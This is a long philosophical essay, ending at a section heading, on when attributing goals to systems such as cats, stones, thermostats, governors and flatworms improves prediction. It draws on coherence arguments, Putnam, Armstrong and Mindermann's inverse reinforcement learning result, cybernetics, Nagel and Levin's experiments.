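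Some people inferred from such "coherence arguments" that a very intelligent machine must have goals, since it would presumably avoid losses of this kind. Rohin Shah replied that this doesn't follow. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his argument with two premises, that any behavior maximizes some utility function and that not all behavior is goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as technically sound but says Shah missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah thinks some behavior really is goal-directed, so he is not the sceptic, but the sceptic needs his first premise, which is easy to prove.

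Let h be everything that has happened to a system up to some moment, and let a be something it might do next. We define

U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the system in fact does after h, and 0 otherwise.

The system then scores 1 at every step, and anything that behaved differently would score less. But if the system could prolong its existence by departing from its usual behavior once, it might lose one point and gain ten later, so its usual behavior would no longer maximize U. We can prevent this by giving the system 0 at every step after its first departure.

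AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a version of the charge based on utility functions over whole histories. Whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. For the cat that chose among four doors twenty times, the function would give 1 to the exact series of doors it chose and 0 to any other. On this interpretation, the cat's two trips to the wrong door were not mistakes, because it wanted to go to those doors on those trials. For the stone, the function would give 1 to a history in which the stone lies still.

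The woman with the fruit is also coherent if she most wanted to make those three swaps in that order. The apple she gave up at the start and the apple she got back at the end are different outcomes if we count the time and what happened in between as part of the outcome. It is therefore hard to see how her behavior alone could show that her preferences are circular.

The most obvious way to block the construction is to require that a utility function depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, not on how the world got there. No utility function would then fit the woman, because it would have to rank cherries above apples, apples above bananas, and bananas above cherries. But this rule excludes some goals that people really have, such as winning a game without cheating. It also lets us give the stone a goal, since being in a particular place is a state of the world. The sceptic's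 first premise is still true if any function of a system's history counts as a goal.

### A rock that runs a chess program

Philosophers have made a similar claim about computation. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam set out to prove that every ordinary open system realizes every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam was arguing against the theory that having a mind means running the right kind of program. If a rock runs every program, on that theory it has every kind of mind. And if a chess computer has its goals because of the program it runs, the rock would have those goals too.

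We can describe a rock as running a simple automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Light, heat and other outside influences constantly affect the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. If we label its conditions over six minutes r₁ to r₆, we can define A as "r₁ or r₃ or r₅" and B as "r₂ or r₄ or r₆". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, as the automaton does. To have it run ten thousand steps of a chess program instead, we divide the six minutes into ten thousand parts and label each part with the matching state of the program. John Searle made the same point in 1990 about the wall behind his desk. He said that some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time, so by the usual definition of computation the wall was running WordStar.

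Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's proof fails, but that it shows the need for a proper account of what it takes for a physical system to run a program. One of his objections is that Putnam's labels cover only what actually happened, while a program also determines what would have happened otherwise. For example, a chess program that replied to one opening move would have had a reply to any other. If someone had carried our rock into the sun during the second minute, it would have been in a condition not on the list r₁ to r₆, which our definitions don't classify as either A or B. So it is not true that the rock would have gone on to A whenever it was in B.

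A goal has to meet the same demand if it is to explain what a system did. The function U for whole histories fails because it gives 0 to every history but the actual one, so we can't use it to work out which door the cat would have chosen if the researcher had put the food somewhere else. We can work this out with the step-by-step version, but only if we already know what the cat would do after every possible h.

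Chalmers found that his demand is easier to meet than it looks. A physical system can run an automaton that takes no inputs if the system contains a reliable clock and a dial that someone could set to different positions. The clock ensures that the system's condition would never repeat, even if things had gone differently, and each dial position can stand for a different starting state. He therefore also requires that the automaton's states have separate components, that each component correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and that these parts affect one another as the program prescribes. A rock is very unlikely to meet these requirements for a chess program.

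In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a limited period, every open system goes through the same series of states as an automaton running a given program on a given input. Bishop thinks this is enough to challenge the view that a machine would have experiences just by running the right program. It seems strange that what a machine feels now should depend on what it would have done with an input it never received.

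He may be right that what a system would have done makes no difference to what it feels. But it does matter to whether a goal model pays rent. A woman playing chess against a machine doesn't yet know which moves she will make, so she needs to know how it would reply to many moves, most of which she will never play.

She also can't use the rock to play chess. To find the rock's "reply" to her move, she would have to work out the reply herself and then attach it as a label to whatever the rock did next. The list of labels gets longer with every move, and she learns nothing from it that she hadn't already worked out.

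### Interpretations that some systems do not fit

John Wentworth's essay "Embedded Naive Bayes" gives a case in which some systems don't fit an interpretation at all. Wentworth wanted to know when we can say that a system such as a cell or a neural network contains a statistical model of its surroundings. He started with one of the simplest models there is, which statisticians call naive Bayes. It combines several pieces of evidence by giving each a score and adding up the scores. (It is naive because it assumes that each piece of evidence goes wrong independently of the others.)

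Suppose a device receives readings x₁ and x₂ from two earthquake sensors and produces an output f(x₁, x₂). To interpret it as a naive Bayes model, we need to find functions G, g₁ and g₂ and a number a such that, for every possible pair of readings,

G(f(x₁, x₂)) = a + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂).

Here a is how likely an earthquake was before any readings, g₁ and g₂ are the evidence from each sensor, and G converts the device's output into a degree of belief. A solution is easy to find if the device simply adds up a score for each sensor, but there may be no useful solution for other devices.

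An alarm that rings when exactly one of the two sensors is on makes a good example. It stays silent when both are off and when both are on, so the evidence must add up to the same total in those two cases:

g₁(off) + g₂(off) = g₁(on) + g₂(on).

It rings in the two remaining cases, so these must also have equal totals:

g₁(on) + g₂(off) = g₁(off) + g₂(on).

Adding the two equations and cancelling gives g₂(off) = g₂(on), and subtracting them gives g₁(off) = g₁(on). The only solution is one in which neither sensor provides any evidence and the alarm's ringing means nothing. We could "interpret" any device that way. A reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out that constant functions always solve the equation, and Wentworth agreed that he needed a further assumption to exclude them. The simplest would be that the functions always increase or always decrease, but he was not yet convinced that this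 was the right one.

The example does not refute the sceptic directly, because having a naive Bayes model is not the same as having a goal, but it does suggest why her first premise seems plausible. A utility function that gives 1 to whatever a system does resembles the constant solution, because it exists for every system and can be written down without examining any of them. Once we specify the kind of interpretation we want and exclude those that work for everything, whether a given system fits is a matter of fact.

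### What a tailor-made goal costs

We don't have to exclude the trivial goals, though the sceptic would be right that nobody has found an agreed way to do so. We can let her use any goal she likes, as long as she counts the bits it takes to state it.

The cat made twenty choices among four doors, so it could have made any of 4²⁰, or 2⁴⁰, series of choices. Tailoring a utility function to one of them takes 40 bits. The function then predicts every choice with certainty, which saves the 40 bits that an observer who thought every door equally likely would have needed to record the choices. The net gain is zero, because the function that gave 1 to the cat's exact choices only restates the record as what the cat wanted.

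| Description of the cat | Bits to state the goal | Bits for the record, given the description | Total bits | Probability for trial 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any door is equally likely | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0.25 for each door |
| It wants food | 4 | 12.55 | 16.55 | 0.9 for the food door |
| It wants exactly these twenty choices | 40 | 0 | 40 | None |

The tailor-made goal also cannot be used to predict the cat's choice on trial 21. The sceptic can extend her function after the cat has chosen, but this takes 2 more bits, exactly as many as it saves. The same problem arises in curve fitting. Any twenty points with different x-values lie on the graph of a polynomial of degree 19 or less, but specifying that polynomial can take twenty numbers. A straight line takes only two and could have missed the points, so it is informative to say that twenty measurements lie close to a line.

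She might be able to state her goal in fewer than 40 bits if the cat's choices were regular, but an observer who described only the habit would save just as many bits. A goal tailored to a behavior never takes fewer bits to state than the shortest description of that behavior.

Some goals are short and accurate but don't improve our predictions. Physicists can predict a thrown ball's path by finding the path on which a quantity called the action is stationary, which often means as small as possible. We could say in one line that the ball "wants" to keep its action low. But physicists can derive the same path from Newton's laws, so this goal doesn't improve the predictions of someone who already uses those laws. Counting bits rules out tailor-made goals, but we also need a fair baseline to rule out goals like the ball's.

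The sceptic's false premise is that someone who says "the cat wants food" means only that some goal or other fits the cat. The speaker has named one goal from a short list, and most of the things the cat could have done would have proved her wrong. The sceptic's other two premises are true. Some goal fits any system if we allow goals of any length, and if that is all we know about a system, we know nothing about it.

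The food goal passes the test only if the cat is right at least fourteen times in twenty, which happens in about 3 of every 100,000 possible series of choices. Even if the sceptic could look at the record and then pick whichever of the sixteen goals on the list fitted best, she would find one that passes on fewer than 1 series in 2,000, as long as each goal picks out one door per trial. The cat's actual gain was about 23 bits. No system for naming goals, if she fixed it in advance, could gain that much on more than about one series in eight million, because there are too few short descriptions to cover more.

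The sceptic's premise would still be true of someone who says that the stone wants to stay where it is. So some attributions of goals are trivial, as the sceptic charges, and we can find out which by counting.

### Apples, pears and rabbits

A better objection than the sceptic's is that even if some goal model of the cat clearly pays rent, another might do so equally well.

*‘Is’ and ‘Ought’ and Rationality*, an essay mainly about whether natural science has room for facts about what people ought to do, raises this charge in the discussion beneath the text. If we see someone pick an apple and eat it, we would naturally say that she wanted an apple and believed that this was one. But she might have wanted a pear and mistaken the apple for one, or wanted to be healthy and believed that the fruit, whatever it was, would do her good. The essayist admits that further observation might seem to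 narrow down the possibilities, but holds that there are arguments to show that the alternatives would still fit what we observe.

In everyday cases, rival explanations need extra assumptions to keep fitting what a person does. If the woman wanted a pear, we would expect her to look surprised at the first bite, and to choose the pear if we offered her both fruits. If she chooses the apple again, someone who still thinks she wanted a pear must add that she can't tell the two apart by taste, and perhaps that she also misread the label. Each addition takes more bits to state. If she wanted to be healthy, she should be equally happy with a carrot. These goals predict different behavior, so a few more trials would probably settle which one she had.

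The arguments the essayist has in mind begin with W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagines a linguist learning an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit parts", and pointing won't help, because nobody can point at a rabbit without pointing at its parts. Quine held that the linguist could use the odd translation if he also changed how he translated other words, such as "same" and "another", so that the whole translation still agreed with everything the speakers were disposed to say.

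Donald Davidson applied this to belief in papers such as "Radical Interpretation". We could work out a person's beliefs from what she says if we knew what her words meant, or work out what her words meant if we knew her beliefs, but at first we know neither. Davidson's solution was charity, which means assuming at the start that most of her beliefs are true. Someone who applied this to the woman with the apple would reject the interpretation on which she thinks it is a pear, because it makes her wrong about what is in her hand.

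One person in the discussion thought this was nothing new, since scientists in every field have evidence that fits more than one theory. Early ways of measuring temperature could disagree, for example when one object felt hotter than another but warmed a third object less. Physicists resolved this by identifying the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules, although this didn't perfectly match what people had meant by "hot". On this view, psychologists can propose similar links between brain states and desires, and see how well they work.

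The essayist answered that the psychological case is worse. It is as if a physicist had to decide whether a track in a cloud chamber came from an electron or a muon, when no further fact could settle the question and every fact could also be explained, more laboriously, without mentioning either particle. The critic was unimpressed by the possibility of a more laborious explanation, since that applies to any theory. He agreed that it would make a big difference if no further fact could settle the question, but he doubted that this was true and thought that Quine underestimated both the evidence available to the linguist and the importance of simplicity. He also wondered whether it would matter, since it is not clear that anyone has a problem if two translations work equally well.

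### Splitting behavior into a goal and a planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves an exact version of the point that the critic doubted. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what people want by watching them. The machine can't assume that people always do what is best for them, since people make systematic mistakes, so it has to infer both what a person wants and how well she pursues it.

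The person's reward function, R, represents what she wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Her policy, π, is what she does in every situation. A planner, p, is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. The machine sees π and has to find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π regardless. On this approach a stone could want to win at chess, if we add that its way of pursuing any goal is to lie still. The sceptic's first premise therefore turns out to be weaker than it could be, since every system fits every goal, and not only one made to measure. It also follows that we should count the bits needed to describe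 the planner as well as those for the goal. (The stone's planner could be very simple, but then it already tells us that the stone will lie still, and the wish to win at chess only takes up more bits.)

Now take a policy for the cat, "go to the door with the food", ignoring its occasional mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann give three ways to split any policy, which for the cat come out as follows:

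- The cat gets a reward of 1 for going to the food door and 0 for anything else, and its planner chooses the action with the highest reward.
- The cat gets a reward of −1 for going to the food door and 0 for anything else, and its planner chooses the action with the lowest reward.
- The cat gets a reward of 0 whatever it does, and its planner sends it to the food door regardless.

The cat could be rational and like food, hate food and be perfectly irrational, or not care about anything. Its behavior would be the same under all three readings, even in situations that never happen, so we can't use Chalmers's demand to choose between them. Electronic circuits have the same ambiguity. A component that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if we read high as "true", but "or" if we read high as "false".

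Choosing the simplest interpretation does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward. They start from the shortest program that specifies any pair producing the right policy. Running that pair's planner on its reward gives the policy itself, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three splits above, so none of the three can be much longer than the shortest. Similarly, reversing the sign of a sensible reward and making its planner reverse it back adds only a few symbols. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which such operations are short. In a contrived language, a single digit could stand for whichever pair we preferred.

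They also argue, without claiming to prove it, that a sensible account of a human being would be considerably longer than these artificial ones, because it would have to specify all our biases. In one experiment, the amount people offered for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full account would have to say how much of each offer was a mistake. People from different cultures disagree about such things, and the same person may give different answers if asked the questions in a different order.

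This part of the argument is weaker. Complete accounts of a person's biases and of her behavior are both long, and the sensible account might be the shortest way to generate that behavior. If so, the shortest programs for the artificial splits would have to contain the sensible one to work out the policy, and would be slightly longer. But this would give the sensible account an advantage of only a few bits, which is too small a difference to justify confidence about what a cat wants.

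Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already has the person's whole policy, and can therefore predict everything the person will do. Attributing a goal to the person couldn't improve those predictions, so their result doesn't show that goals fail the "paying rent" test for observers who know less. An observer who has seen the cat only with doors can still predict much more by supposing that it wants food, including that it will look for food in tunnels. She could get the same predictions by supposing that the cat hates food and always does the opposite of what would serve its goal. Giving the cat more time to think wouldn't decide between the two explanations, because if it then found the food more often, it could have become better either at getting what it wants or at acting against its own goal.

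These two observers make the same predictions, like the people who disagreed about whether a falling tree makes a sound. But they would try to help the cat in different ways, because the first would feed it and the second would take the food away. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with this kind of mistake, in which a helper acts on the wrong goal. They use a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does for a person whose reward function it can't identify, there is some reward function on which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

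Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that identifying the right goal requires assumptions that can't be learned from observation, however much of it we do. These "normative assumptions" concern what a creature is likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. Davidson's charity is one, and so is Dennett's rule that people generally want comfort and freedom from pain. They infer that we must already share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. The cat's owner relies on one when she fills the bowl because the cat runs to it.

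## Telling a thermostat from a stone

Armstrong and Mindermann's result leaves open whether a cat likes or hates food, but the cat clearly keeps ending up at the food. An observer can check this by interfering with the cat. If she carries it across the room, it walks back, and if she shuts the door, it may try the window. If she moves a stone, it stays where she put it. This disturbance test seems to be the simplest way to tell systems with goals from systems without them, but it has proved hard to state in a way that gives the right answers.

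### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to an essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). The essay ignores what a thing is made of and classifies only its behavior, defined as any change in the thing relative to its surroundings. Behavior is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws an object. Active behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with something else.

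"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, but admits that this is vague and relies partly on examples. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final condition, so its behavior is not purposeful. The behavior of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful. The torpedo uses negative feedback, correcting its course with signals from the target as it travels. Feedback can also fail, as when a patient with damage to the cerebellum lifts a glass of water to his mouth and his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills, much like a machine that overcorrects.

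Some purposeful behavior has no feedback while it is happening. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from its eyes to alter the movement, so if the frog jumped at the last moment the snake would miss. Someone who applied the disturbance test only during the strike would wrongly conclude that the snake wasn't after the frog.

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that on this definition a perfectly still object, such as a stone in a stream, "behaves" whenever things around it move. He also noted that the essay doesn't define "correlation", which ordinarily covers any mutual relationship between two things. A stone that rolls off a cliff ends up in some relationship to the beach, so requiring a final condition rules out very little. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained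 that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the essay.

The 1943 scheme still excludes the rolling stone, because the stone doesn't supply its own energy. But whether a system supplies its own energy depends on where we draw its boundary. *The Teleological Mechanism*, an essay that recommends the scheme, asks whether a plant is passive because its energy comes from the sun or active because it stores that energy and uses it later. Rosenblueth and his colleagues classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird only uses energy in the air. On that classification, a gull soaring towards a fishing boat would have no purpose, however often it corrected its course. Feedback seems a better criterion than energy, and an observer can look for it by interfering with the system.

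### A thermostat in numbers

Dennett's minimal case of a system with beliefs and desires, the thermostat, is also the easiest control system to work through. Suppose it is 10°C outside and someone has set the thermostat to 20°C. This is its set point, the value to which a control system returns a variable after a disturbance. When the room is at exactly 20°C, the heater gives enough heat to keep it 10 degrees warmer than the air outside. For each degree that the room falls below 20°C, the heater adds enough to warm it by another 30 degrees. (Many household thermostats only switch the heater on and off, but a heater that adjusts smoothly makes the arithmetic easier.)

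If the temperature outside falls to 0°C, the room settles at a temperature T such that

T = 0 + 10 + 30 × (20 − T).

This gives 31T = 610, so T is about 19.68°C. If the heater had stayed at its old output, the room would have fallen to 10°C. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Change | Room if the heater's output stayed fixed (°C) | Room with the thermostat working (°C) | Change in heating (degrees of warming) |
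|---|---|---|---|
| Outside temperature falls by 10 degrees | 10 | 19.68 | +9.68 |
| A second heater adds 5 degrees | 25 | 20.16 | −4.84 |
| A candle makes the sensor read 5 degrees too high | 20 | 15.16 | −4.84 |
| Someone turns the dial to 22°C | 20 | 21.94 | +1.94 |

The small error that remains depends on the loop gain, which measures how strongly the system's output affects its own input. Here it is −30, negative because the heater opposes the error. A disturbance of size d leaves an error of d/(1 − loop gain), which for the cold spell is 10/31, or 0.32 degrees. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, reports a typical minimum loop gain of about −30 for people who used a stick to hold a bar of light steady on a screen while a computer pushed it at random. At that gain, they cancelled about 97% of each disturbance.

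Powers's main claim is that control systems control what they sense. In the candle example, the thermostat keeps its sensor close to 20°C while the room gets cold, so the description "it keeps the room at 20°C" predicts correctly only when the sensor and the room are at the same temperature.

To find out what a system is controlling, a tester can disturb its perceptual input in various ways and see which actions follow, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. She guesses at a variable, works out how far a disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the change, and then makes the disturbance. If the variable moves that far, the guess was wrong. If it hardly moves, she looks for the action that cancelled the disturbance and checks that control disappears when the system can no longer sense the variable. A stone fails this test for position because,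 when pushed a metre along the ground, it ends up a metre away.

The thermostat has no sensor outside, but an observer who only watched might conclude that the heater responds to the weather. She would see it work harder as the temperature outside falls, in an almost perfectly straight line. The slope of that line depends mostly on how fast the house loses heat. Powers gives the example of a bird that turns its head to follow a bug. The turn matches the bug's movement very precisely because of the geometry of the eye, so we learn little from it about the bird's nervous system, except that the bird keeps the image in one place.

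Powers also shows how much can be predicted from a single set point. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a rat gets one pellet of food for every ten presses of a lever and presses twenty times a minute. If the rat is controlling the rate at which food arrives, its set point is two pellets a minute. If each pellet instead takes twenty presses, the rat should press forty times a minute. If each pellet still takes ten presses but the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the rat should press only ten times a minute, and if she adds two, it should stop. Someone who believed only that food encourages pressing would not expect free food to stop it. Powers notes that earlier experiments agree with this pattern, though he expects it to fail on extreme schedules, where the effort itself becomes a disturbance.

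In the comments on Ammann's *On the nature of purpose* (2021), Richard Kennaway proposes that a purpose is the reference input of a control system, the signal that fixes its set point. He grants that the thermostat's designer had a purpose first, but says that once someone has installed the thermostat, the purpose is physically present in it. We can use the dial setting to predict the room's temperature without deciding whether the room ought to be at that temperature.

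### The ball in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel turned the disturbance test into two conditions. A system's behavior is plastic if the system can reach its goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts when something threatens to prevent the goal. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both conditions with the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it.

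But a marble in a bowl also meets both conditions. It can reach the bottom from any side, and it rolls back if someone pushes it up. Nagel admitted that if every such system counted, nearly all processes would have goals and the concept would be superfluous.

Nagel's answer was to require that the variables governing the system be independent. The standard example is the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weights spin on hinged arms, and as the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. If an engineer unhitches the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread, so one corrects the other only because of how someone has connected them. Nagel held that the marble's variables are not independent in this way, because the laws of nature make its position in the bowl determine the force that pushes it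 back.

Bedau replies that we can take the marble's system apart too. If we smash the bowl, a push on the marble no longer produces a force that returns it to the bottom. We can also remove that force without breaking anything, by lifting the marble out of the bowl and putting it on a table, so it doesn't help Nagel that unhitching the governor leaves both parts whole.

Bedau tries several other readings of Nagel's condition. Requiring two independent variables admits a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces admits a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it. If the two forces also have to be coordinated, the condition excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood. If the restoring forces have to be independent of the disturbing ones, it excludes most systems that really have goals,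 because in those systems a larger disturbance produces a larger correction. Requiring more complicated causes doesn't help, because we can always build a more complicated pendulum that has them.

Bedau concludes that the marble has no purpose because its movement has no value to anyone. A marble in a bowl acquires a purpose if it forms part of an animal's organ of balance, or if a person uses it to check whether a table is stable, because its movement then benefits someone. This fits many of our intuitions, but it's not clear that it helps with prediction. The marble rolls the same way whether or not anyone benefits. Similarly, a thermostat in an abandoned house keeps the temperature at 20°C until the gas runs out, and we would predict its behavior as we did before.

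The 1943 distinction between active and passive behavior excludes the marble more convincingly. Someone who pushes the marble up the side supplies the energy that brings it back, whereas the heater burns its own fuel. This is a real physical difference, but relying on it also means excluding the soaring gull.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite disturbances. A ball in a valley meets this definition, but a rock on a beach doesn't, because although it stays in one piece, it doesn't tend to move from a wide range of configurations to a narrower one. The definition also excludes a satellite, which stays in its new orbit if something nudges it, and billiard balls, which come to rest in a different arrangement if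 someone moves one of them.

Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. If we put a barrier across the slope, a ball rolling by itself stops behind it, but a capable robot lifts the ball over. Flint places systems on a continuous scale according to how many kinds of disturbance they can overcome and how large the disturbances can be. Systems also differ in how easily we can give them a new target. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it take the ball to the top of the valley instead, whereas a microscopic change to the valley generally wouldn't send the ball somewhere else.

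So Nagel's condition doesn't exclude the ball, and Flint's definition isn't meant to. Excluding it on Flint's scale would require a cutoff, and any choice of cutoff seems arbitrary. The rent test doesn't need a cutoff between kinds of system, because it compares descriptions. "The ball rolls downhill" predicts everything that "the ball wants to be at the bottom" does, and it also predicts that the ball will stop behind the barrier. The goal description gets this wrong unless we add that the ball is very bad at pursuing its goal. A thermostat's owner, unlike its engineer, has no other rule that predicts the thermostat's behavior as well as "it keeps its sensor at the number on the dial".

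### The stone that follows the path of stationary action

A thrown stone is a harder case than a ball in a bowl, because the principle of stationary action, which predicts its flight, sounds like a goal. Physicists define the action of a path as the stone's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the duration of the flight. The stone takes a path whose action is stationary, meaning that very small changes to the path make almost no difference to the action, as long as the path still starts and finishes at the same places and times.

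Suppose someone throws a stone straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later, and we want to know how high it went. We can try a range of paths on which its height after t seconds is H × t × (2 − t) metres, so that it reaches its peak of H metres after one second. For each kilogram of stone the action, in joule-seconds, is

(4/3) × (H² − 9.8H).

This comes to −27.2 for a peak of 3 metres, −32.0 for 4.9 metres and −26.1 for 7 metres. The stone actually reaches 4.9 metres, the height with the lowest value. Pierre-Louis Maupertuis, who published an early version of the principle of least action in the 1740s, took it as evidence of God's wisdom. If "the stone wants to keep its action low" gives the right height, it seems to pay rent.

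Most physicists would say that it doesn't, because the same principle covers planets, pendulums and light. Suppes reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (2012) that Nagel used principles of this kind to argue that the language of purposes can't be what makes biology a special kind of science, since we can put even mechanics into it. This generality shows that the stone's "goal" doesn't distinguish it from other objects, but it is a weak reason to say that the description pays no rent. Newton's laws cover all of these objects except light, and they still make predictions. The principle of stationary action also rules out all but a few paths, so it isn't trivial in the way that a tailor-made utility function is.

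A better reason is that Newton's laws give the same height, ½ × 9.8 × 1², or 4.9 metres. But a physicist who starts with the action doesn't need Newton's laws either, and for many problems the action is easier to use. She can, however, drop the word "wants" without losing anything. The word can even mislead her, because the action is stationary but not always as low as possible. When a pendulum swings for more than half of its full back-and-forth cycle, some nearby paths have less action than the one it takes.

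The strongest reason is that a thrown stone doesn't work around obstacles. If someone puts a wall in front of it, it bounces off and lands somewhere else, rather than finding another way to the place where it would have landed. A defender could say that the stone's goal was only to follow a path of stationary action, which it still does when it bounces. But no obstacle could frustrate that goal, so we can't apply the disturbance test to it.

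The principle also uses information in the opposite way from a goal. We had to know where and when the stone's flight ended to find how high it went, and the principle filled in the path. When Yudkowsky's friend drove to the airport, we could predict the destination from the goal, but not the route. Physicists can turn the principle into an equation that predicts the end from the start, but Newton's laws give the same equation.

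Nagel thought our verdicts on such cases might change with our knowledge. Before Newton, people explained falling bodies and rising smoke by saying that each tended toward its natural place, but later physicists stopped describing them this way. In a passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel leaves open whether the distinction between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis.

### Free energy and the governor

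The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free energy principle, which covers both stones and brains. Anything that remains distinct from its surroundings has a boundary through which the inside and the outside affect each other. According to the principle, we can describe the inside of many such things as if it were estimating what is outside, and the thing as keeping its "surprise" low. Surprise is how improbable a thing's sensory states are, given the kind of thing it is, so a fish on a riverbank would have high surprise. Free energy is never less than surprise and is easier to calculate.

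A stone lying in the sun has a boundary, and its inside warms up as the air does, so we could call its inner temperature an estimate of the temperature outside. Friston and several colleagues resist taking such descriptions much further in "Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things" (2023), which presents the free energy principle as a kind of least-action principle. They distinguish active particles from inert ones, which have no states through which their inside acts on the outside. They also pick out a "strange" kind that we can describe as inferring its own actions, and suggest that only this kind may be suitable for describing sentient behavior. A stone seems to be an obvious example of an inert particle, although it warms the air around it after sunset.

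Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg tested how much such descriptions tell us in their 2020 paper "Predictions in the eye of the beholder". They used the Watt governor, some philosophers' standard example of a system that regulates something without representing it. They wrote down a statistical model of a steam engine and showed that the governor's equations have the form of a system that uses this model to reduce its prediction errors. They suggested that the model is only an implicit description for an observer, and did not conclude that the governor has beliefs about steam engines. They also suggested that if almost any system fits such a description, it may explain little about minds.

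This objection seems right about the governor. An engineer who learns that the arms "predict" the engine's speed still expects the same speed after the same disturbance. But the principle might still help someone make useful predictions. Its defenders often compare it to the principle of stationary action, which also yields no specific predictions until a physicist puts in the energies of a particular system. A researcher who used the defenders' principle to model one animal could make predictions about its behavior that turn out to be wrong, so her model could pay rent even if the principle alone doesn't.

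### Levin's worms and tadpoles

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, wants to determine by experiment which systems have goals. In "Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere" (2022), he treats the claim that a group of cells has a goal as a claim about which methods will work for predicting and controlling the group. We have to alter a mechanical clock's parts to change what it does, but we can turn a thermostat's dial to a new set point without understanding the wiring. If cells have a set point for the shape of a body, a researcher might be able to change it and let the cells build the new shape.

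Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind in 2017. Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a head and a tail from a piece of their middle. The researchers cut out such pieces and briefly exposed them to octanol, a chemical that blocks the electrical connections between cells. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end, and most of the others grew into normal-looking worms. When the researchers cut these normal-looking worms again, this time in plain water, about the same proportion grew two heads. The worms differed from ordinary ones in the pattern of voltage across the body, but not in their tissues, the distribution of their stem cells or the activity of the main genes that tell head from tail. When the researchers reversed this difference, the worms went back to growing one head.

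The result supports Levin's claim about control, since the researchers changed what the worms would build later without changing their genes. But they may not have needed the idea of a goal. The paper also describes the voltage pattern as a switch with more than one stable state, and a physiologist who thought of it that way could have planned the same experiment. The switch may be the better description, because a worm with a set point of two heads should grow two heads every time, and these worms did so only one time in four.

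Other critics object to putting thermostats, cells and people on one scale. Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argued in 2024, in "Naturalizing relevance realization", that an organism has to work out for itself what matters in its surroundings, whereas for an algorithm someone else has always settled this in advance. If they are right, no improvement to a thermostat would give it a goal in the sense that a worm has one. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) attributes goals much more widely but requires less of them. It follows Nagel's account and gives the example of a dung beetle that finds its direction from polarized light in the sky. The light directs the beetle, and we don't have to suppose that the light intends anything. One could say the same of the voltage pattern that directs a worm's cells.

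An earlier experiment from Levin's laboratory is closer to the original disturbance test. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin disrupted the development of frog embryos so that they became tadpoles with misshapen faces. Over the next few months, the displaced jaws and gill arches moved towards their normal shapes and positions. Their movements differed significantly from those in ordinary tadpoles, so the tissues weren't simply repeating a fixed series of steps. The researchers proposed that the structures somehow measure their position relative to neighbouring organs, which a biologist could test by moving those organs.

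## Measuring how much a goal model predicts

The disturbance test shows whether a system corrects for a particular interference, but not how much better we can predict the system by attributing a goal to it. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have tried to measure this by expressing Dennett's intentional stance mathematically. Most compare a goal model with a baseline, as the calculation for the cat and the four doors did. But they choose different baselines, so they disagree even about how much attributing a goal helps us predict a stone.

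### Agents and devices

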